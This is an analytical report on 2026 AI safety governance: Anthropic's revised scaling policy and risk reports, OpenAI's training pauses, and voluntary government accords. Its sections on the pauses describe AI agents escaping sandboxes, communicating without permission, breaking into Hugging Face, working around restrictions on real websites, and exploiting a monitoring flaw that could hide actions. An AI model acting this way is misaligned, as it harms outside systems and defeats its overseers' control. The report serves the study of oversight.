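Version 3.0 introduced two documents to compensate. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of goals, such as finding more weaknesses in Anthropic's own systems than the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty have found. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but not "hard commitments". It may change them, though it says it will try not to lower them just because it has missed them. By 2 April it had met two goals, including the launch of its security projects, and had set more detailed goals for those projects.

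The *Risk Report* matters more for verification. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an assessment of the dangers of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. Each report must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than the public ones, including any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic starts using such a model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising that it has done so. The reports therefore cover internal deployment, about which outsiders have had little information. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

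Anthropic still decides for itself whether to go ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and make the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

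Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted it so heavily that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Company leaders or the trust decide whether that is so. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see nearly everything. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings within 30 days, including whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic may redact the public version for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets, for public safety, or for privacy.

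The policy has no notice period. The board can approve a new version after consulting the trust, and Anthropic only has to publish it by the day it takes effect. A company relying on Anthropic's restraint could therefore get no advance warning of a change, whereas Russia had six months to prepare for the end of the ABM Treaty.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

Anthropic mainly argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might then be less safe than if it had continued. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it acted on an expectation, like a party that leaves an agreement because it suspects the others soon will.

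The company also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic did adopt the stricter safeguards in these cases, but it had little evidence to persuade others to do the same.

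Governments had also not stepped in as Anthropic had hoped. The company pointed to an American political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety. Its higher standards might also be impossible for one company to meet. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

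Williams and Freund also report the argument that the pledge discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. The uncertainty over AI R&D-4 makes this worry understandable. But the same incentive exists wherever a developer evaluates its own models, and Anthropic could have removed it by using an outside evaluator while keeping the pledge.

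### Whether the pledge had ever bound anyone

Critics concluded that a commitment is not binding if the company that made it can rewrite it. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes this argument most fully. The policy was voluntary, so the main penalty for abandoning it was the anger of people who had relied on it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, saw that anger as another reason not to make hard commitments. Mowshowitz replies that the anger was what enforced the policy. He argues that if a company can treat every revision as routine, it faces no penalty for revising, and its next promise deserves less trust.

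Much of the dispute is about what Anthropic had led people to believe. The policy always allowed revisions, but Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said Anthropic would pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. When a commenter complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that they were "very clear" and that the commenter had evidently not read the policy. Hubinger later explained he had meant only that the lines were clear, and had not ruled out Anthropic moving them.

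Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies AI governance, added that Anthropic and its staff used the pledge to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed with much of this. He wrote that the pledge's first version and many statements by staff had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that this deserved criticism. But he disagreed about regulation, and argued that trying out such rules voluntarily had exposed their faults before any legislature made them law.

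Thomas also disclosed that staff had been able to see early discussion of something like version 3.0 since January 2025. Anthropic published two more versions of the old pledge after that. Mowshowitz understood that the board had approved the new policy only "very recently", but for about a year employees had reason to doubt a promise that the public still read as firm.

Other defenders at Anthropic put less weight on the promise. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping would not have helped anyone and denied that the change was a U-turn. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop. Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause because of the old text. Habryka called that text unworkable and thought the company was right to drop it, but wanted it to answer for making the promise. Mowshowitz gave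 the company credit for announcing the change before breaking the rule.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would ignore when it mattered. They also see a loss, because a pause would have been a costly signal that the danger was real and could have moved governments to act. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will attract much less attention. They fear that other developers will weaken their own promises without adding similar reports. They also think a company that blames a lack of regulation should campaign harder for it.

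The strongest evidence that the pledge had an effect is ASL-3. Anthropic says it built its filters against chemical and biological misuse to comply with the pledge, and it had them in place when Opus 4 needed them. It also says the cost to the company was reasonable. The pledge thus influenced Anthropic's behaviour while compliance was affordable, and the company withdrew it before compliance became very expensive. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause, but it never did. Anthropic delayed a training run later in 2026, after it had withdrawn the pledge.

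### Four more versions by July

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in its first five months. Most of the effort went into defining when AI has sped up AI research so much that the company must treat its models as highly capable. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold was met if the models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if Anthropic observed or expected a doubling in the rate of AI progress, plausibly because of automation.

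Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test. Suppose a developer normally triples both the compute it uses and its efficiency each year, so its effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it would make two years of progress in one, and its effective scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling each researcher's output would probably achieve much less, because compute and other constraints would still limit progress.

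Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, made the threshold harder to reach. Version 3.1 had compared actual progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also compares it with the fastest sustained progress that the company had seen before AI contributed much. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate, but AI tools kept it steady. Progress would then be double what it would have been otherwise, which could have met the test in version 3.1 but cannot meet the test in version 3.4. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect self-reinforcing AI progress, and that a steady pace would be a poor sign of that. The argument is reasonable, but the company changed the threshold while its models were approaching it.

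Other amendments strengthened outside checks. From April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review and had to approve the reviewers. From July, Anthropic had to disclose every redaction in a public report. But the July version also let fewer employees check the company's work. Anthropic had previously promised to show the unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promised to show them to at least 200 employees and to give the rest a lightly redacted version.

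Version 3.1 also stated that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in situations that the appendix did not cover. The company had always been free to do so. Outsiders can learn something about the company's intentions from the statement, but they could not use it to show that Anthropic had failed to pause when it should have.

### What outside reviewers found

METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for the work, though AI companies give it access to their models. In a pilot review, METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions were on balance justified. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of the company's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 for its review.

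METR was more critical of the first Risk Report, from February 2026. In a review published that May (METR, 2026), it found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and said that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought that Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all the research by itself.

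The second Risk Report came out in August and ran to 186 pages. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not yet twice as fast. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have asked for an external review but had not.

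The August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The gap affected the company's rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Maintaining those filters was the firmest promise that Anthropic still made unilaterally. The disclosure counts in favour of the Risk Reports, but for months neither the public nor the company knew of the weakness.

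METR spent 11 weeks that autumn examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop it. Employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, so METR's objections to the February survey also apply to it.

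In a separate review, also published in November, METR concluded that the August Risk Report had understated the acceleration. Part of the difference may be due to timing, since METR's assessment covered three new internal models, only one of which Anthropic had finished training before August. The two also measured slightly different things. Anthropic compared its speed with what it would have been without AI, while METR's benchmark figure was relative to Anthropic's past speed. But Anthropic's own estimate was rising quickly too. About six weeks before METR published, the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A report that comes out every three to six months can be out of date before the next one appears.

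The public could not check METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to METR's statement, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal.

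Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up was commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, this problem will get worse as AI accelerates research further, because the explanation will become more useful to rivals and the case for hiding it from the public stronger.

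Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The policy requires a doubling, and METR's published central estimate was just under that, with a wide margin of error. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, five days after METR's report, the company said it had met the threshold based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed from current models.

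Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop training. It made outside review compulsory for any heavily redacted Risk Report covering such a model. It also triggered the appendix on competitors, which requires a delay only if Anthropic is well ahead or its rivals are demonstrably safe. Version 2.2 also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, but crossing that one would have required the company to pause unless it could show that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic removed that requirement less than nine months before it announced that it had crossed the threshold.

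## The pauses in training and testing of 2026

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has a public policy on catastrophic risks, called the Preparedness Framework. In 2026 it twice stopped training some of its most capable models because models had got out of environments that should have kept them off the internet. It also withheld a finished model that did poorly in safety tests. Anthropic stopped some of its testing for similar reasons.

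### What the Preparedness Framework required

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version, summarised in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, *High* and *Critical*. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

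OpenAI had set no thresholds for some other dangers, including "long-range autonomy" and "undermining safeguards", because it was still working out how to test for them. Much of what went wrong in 2026 fits those two descriptions.

The revision also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders could at least check whether a rival had released a system. Anthropic's 2024 clause was looser because it also covered a rival that was only about to pass a threshold.

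Thresholds are of little use unless tests show when a model has crossed them. In the same month as the revision, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving evaluators only days, sometimes less than a week, to test its most powerful models, down from six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, and pointed to automated tools and to tests on near-final versions of its models. Automation can shorten a test without making it worse, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI's tests had stayed as good. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, noted that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

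### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's first pause of 2026 was small. The company had given some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not predicted. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour getting round its restrictions and then published the results on a public website. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that could interrupt the model. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged that what they missed was minor, so it restored limited access. It described these events in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, several weeks after access had resumed.

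On the same day, OpenAI's staff established that models in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026) and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated using data from OpenAI and found that about 1,200 *agents*, copies of a model working on separate tasks, had communicated with one another without permission. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

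OpenAI had run the evaluation with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what dangerous abilities the models had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The company had also not been monitoring this evaluation, although it monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents. It believes that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

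One OpenAI team had noticed in late May that agents had reached the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. Staff fixed the faults they knew about and restarted the evaluations, and by 8 July the agents had got out again. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

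Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents had caused it during a dangerous test. OpenAI made the connection four days later and went public the next day.

### The two-week pause and the Critical threshold

OpenAI responded on 20 July by shutting down the service in which models ran code during training, and then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August, after this pause had ended, OpenAI made it public in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

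OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer. It first wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its safeguards worked and its models behaved as intended. It gave no date and did not say how much evidence would be enough.

A separate restriction came directly from the framework. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had not established that Astra had done so, but said early results meant it could not rule this out, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress. The framework then required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its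 own models because of its hacking skills. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not attribute the two-week pause to a threshold. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited a general commitment to step in when capabilities start to outpace the company's ability to keep models safe. The framework thus worked as written for Astra but barely addressed the incident that had done actual damage. OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

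Anthropic said at first that its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But in the same month it disclosed that it had suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and high-risk training environments after its models took several unauthorised actions. It resumed most of the training after improving monitoring and isolation, according to Report's *Axios* (2026), a Russian-language summary of Axios' reporting.

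### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it monitors all tool use. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored tasks, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI also moved staff to safety and security work, and reported great cost and delays to its research without giving a sum.

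The restrictions on Astra slowed OpenAI as a whole much less than they slowed Astra. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power that the company gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the week after 7 August. The amount for other models rose by 17.2 per cent that week, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall.

The size of the overall slowdown follows from these figures. Let *A* be the earlier amount for Astra and *N* the earlier amount for all the other models. Then

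0.172*N* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*,

so *N* is about 2.9 times *A*, and Astra had been using about a quarter of the total. The part of the fall that other models did not offset was 0.15 × 0.592*A*, or about 0.09*A*. That is only about 2 per cent of the total.

An inspector who could measure only total compute would hardly have noticed that OpenAI had restricted its most dangerous model. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover what developers do with the compute that a restriction frees. If a developer can use that compute for other frontier models, it gives up less by pausing and can keep the pause more easily, but its rivals have less reassurance that it has slowed down.

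### The September halt

The August safeguards partly failed about a month after OpenAI announced them. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the internet and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI considered this "a lot less severe" than some earlier incidents but took it seriously because it was the first since the company had strengthened its defences. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the improvements were not enough.

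The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Staff expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, they were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had said that, after the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If that rule applied here, they took about five times as long as it allowed.

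OpenAI then halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes two conditions for restarting from the company's incident report. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Micah Carroll, who leads the company's preparations for AI that improves itself, described a broader halt, writing that all inference for the most capable models had stopped, with or without tools. Outsiders therefore could not be sure exactly what OpenAI had suspended.

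While the halt covered evaluation, OpenAI could still keep to its framework by holding back the affected models until it had tested them.

OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had reached the internet, even though the training had correctly penalised that behaviour. It planned a new run with more work on alignment. It had similarly quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident after that incident. Both decisions went further than a pause, after which a developer can continue with the same model.

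### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while the halt was still in force, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though nobody outside the company had forced it to. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Siasat Daily reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

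The timing supports more than one view of OpenAI's motives. The announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump, when evidence of restraint was useful. But it also came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, which would have been a good occasion to present a new flagship model. The delay therefore had a plausible commercial cost, which makes it somewhat more convincing than a statement of concern would have been.

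The academics quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of the halt. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process, and wanted independent oversight of how OpenAI had made this one. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical. He said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change there is, and called for enforceable rules led by governments.

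### The restart and who could confirm it

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A rival that had slowed its own work in response to the halt would have waited 22 days to learn that OpenAI had started again.

OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, The Tribune reported. That count starts on 20 September, the day of the incident, but OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run and decided on the wider halt later, so the full halt was probably shorter. News reports of the restart did not say whether the largest planned run, on hold since the summer, had also gone ahead.

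To meet its second condition, OpenAI had teams of AI agents, using its strongest models, attack its training environment. If they did this during the halt, as the condition implies, the halt had an exception for testing the repairs. The agents escaped and reached the live internet. They also found a previously unknown danger in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, which its maintainers then fixed in a new release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

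OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and barred internet access during training. It reported that the agents had found no route to the internet that was trivial to exploit while hiding from its monitors. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't rule out harder routes like the one the agents used in July, when they escaped by combining several unknown flaws.

OpenAI decided when to stop and when its conditions for restarting had been met. In August it had promised clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve a restart, but its announcement did not say who those people were. The September conditions were more specific than a promise to wait until it felt "confident", but an outsider would still have needed access to OpenAI's systems to check them.

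METR and Redwood had had some access of this kind. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to try out an embedded evaluation. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it had in use, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

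The evaluators' review could not have confirmed the October restart in any case, because it covered the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, two months before the September incident. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, although METR had that right in its later assessment of Anthropic. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

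Outsiders have been better at detecting escapes than at checking pauses, because an agent that attacks someone else's system may leave traces there. Transluce, an independent research group, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, Kahn reported. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn's article appeared. But outsiders often depend on the company to tell them about escapes. The Australian authorities learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on a government health website in June. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

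A paused training run leaves no traces on anyone else's computers, so if OpenAI had restarted a few days earlier than it said, probably nobody outside the company would have known.

### When the test is the hazard

Government testers had the same problem as the companies. On 25 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a routine cybersecurity evaluation in which models had to break into simulated networks. It switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their underlying ability, and gave them live internet access so they could work more like a human attacker. The instructions named the systems the models were allowed to attack and several that were off limits. Models from two companies nevertheless went beyond the limits of the test. OpenAI disclosed that its model was involved in two of the 19 events AISI identified, and another company's models in the rest. Having an independent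 evaluator run a test instead of the developer can make the result more credible, but it does not make the test safer.

Anthropic took a broader precaution in October, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended access even though it considered the impact of these actions minimal.

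Anthropic's suspension differs from OpenAI's September halt because Anthropic stopped only the use of live web access in its tests and could go on testing offline. A developer can do this and still keep a promise to evaluate its models, and other people's websites are safer. But it widens the evaluation gap, since a model that will browse the web for its users may behave differently on an offline copy. OpenAI made the same trade-off when it restarted, because it also moved its training and evaluation offline.

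OpenAI's first pause of the year suggests how much this could matter. The company had already run its standard evaluations on its long-running model, but the faults that led OpenAI to withdraw the model appeared only once staff were using it.

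## Voluntary accords between governments and developers: Seoul 2024 and the White House 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote their own safety policies, so each could change its policy without asking anyone. Developers have also made joint promises in front of governments, most importantly at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and at a White House meeting in September 2026. Governments helped arrange both sets of promises but gained no legal power over a company that later abandoned them.

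### The promise at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before and during training and at deployment. Each also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk "would be deemed intolerable", according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

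The promise covered development as well as release, so on paper it could require a company to stop a training run. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether a model had crossed them. The signatories noted that their approaches "may evolve in the future" as the science developed. They promised to be open about how they applied the commitments, unless this would reveal more sensitive commercial information than the benefit to society justified. They also agreed to give governments more information than they gave the public.

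Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the voluntary approach had serious flaws. They compared AI with medicines, which companies need a regulator's approval to sell, and argued that evaluations are meaningless if nobody can block a dangerous release. They wanted Britain to make access to models, training data and documentation a condition of doing business there.

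### What the signatories did afterwards

Late publication has been the easiest failure to see. The signatories had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By then xAI had published only a draft, which covered future models it was not yet developing. It gave itself three more months to finish, missed that deadline, and published a full version in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish its *model card*, which reports the model's test results. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

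Some signatories seem to have published no framework. Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with frameworks like Anthropic's in early 2026, so at least four of the original sixteen had nothing comparable.

The promise to stop is much harder to assess. It came closest to working as intended in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed development of Astra because of a threshold in its own framework. Anthropic had removed its pledge to pause from its policy that February. Critics could call this a retreat from Seoul, but Anthropic could plausibly deny any breach, because it had promised only to follow thresholds it chose itself, under an approach that might evolve.

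### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 began as a draft from Meta. The company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed AI regulation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then approached Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, about principles that the main AI companies could all accept, and sent a draft to other executives, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). President Trump signed the one-page accord with Zuckerberg, Huang and executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

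The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2024 Seoul commitments.

ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised:

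- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
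- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The main difference from the Seoul commitments is that the accord sets no threshold at which a company must stop. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do, so a developer with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. The clause on hacking is stricter because companies commit to a result, but a company that breaks it has promised only to fix the problem.

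The four layers include no penalties and do not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out. The auditor could be an embedded evaluator or a firm that visits once a year. Companies can decide whether to publish the findings, and the government gets no oversight power, according to Business Today's *Trump’s AI push*. The signatories also did not promise to send the audits to the government, and at first they set no deadlines.

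The companies in the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. These meetings could expose them to legal trouble, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. According to Outlook India, a company that ignores it may face criticism from politicians, investors and customers, but the accord creates no offence or fine and gives the government no new power to block a model. In the simple model of the incentive to leave, the cost *C* is therefore whatever those groups choose to impose. They can respond only if they learn of the breach, which is difficult when a company can keep an audit private.

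Existing laws may constrain the companies more than the accord does. In a class action over the Hugging Face attack, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI broke a California law on computer access and that the agents' autonomy is no defence, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But such a case can begin only after someone has been harmed, whereas the accord is meant to prevent harm.

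### The case for self-policing and the case against

Supporters of the accord argue that legislators cannot keep up with the technology. Johnson told reporters that progress in AI had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force, and that consensus on a law was "elusive". Trump said frontier models were so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them. Zuckerberg presented the accord as a start that the whole industry could accept. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord was an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety.

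Speed is an advantage of voluntary accords. The companies went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, while Congress remained deadlocked. But they could agree so quickly partly because the text required little of them. The Associated Press noted that some signatories were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and warned that the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord also leaves in place an arrangement that the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) identified as a problem, in which claims about the safety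 of AI systems rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select.

OpenAI's experience shows how the first two layers can fail. According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored its staff's concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. An internal team can only protect the public if managers listen to it. The accord tries to address this through the board committee, which is supposed to hear from the team directly. This might have helped at OpenAI, though the directors of a company in a close race share many of its managers' incentives.

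### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after the signing, Trump announced a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027.

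Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public government website in August and one in May. The force, which did not yet have a charter, responded by telling AI companies to report such behaviour and correct it immediately. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but did not explain how it would monitor companies or punish those that failed to report, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

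Days later, Clayton still said the force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The October demand therefore probably had no more legal force than the accord. But it did address one gap in the accord, which does not require companies to tell the government about incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks, while Clayton runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The force's first official meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

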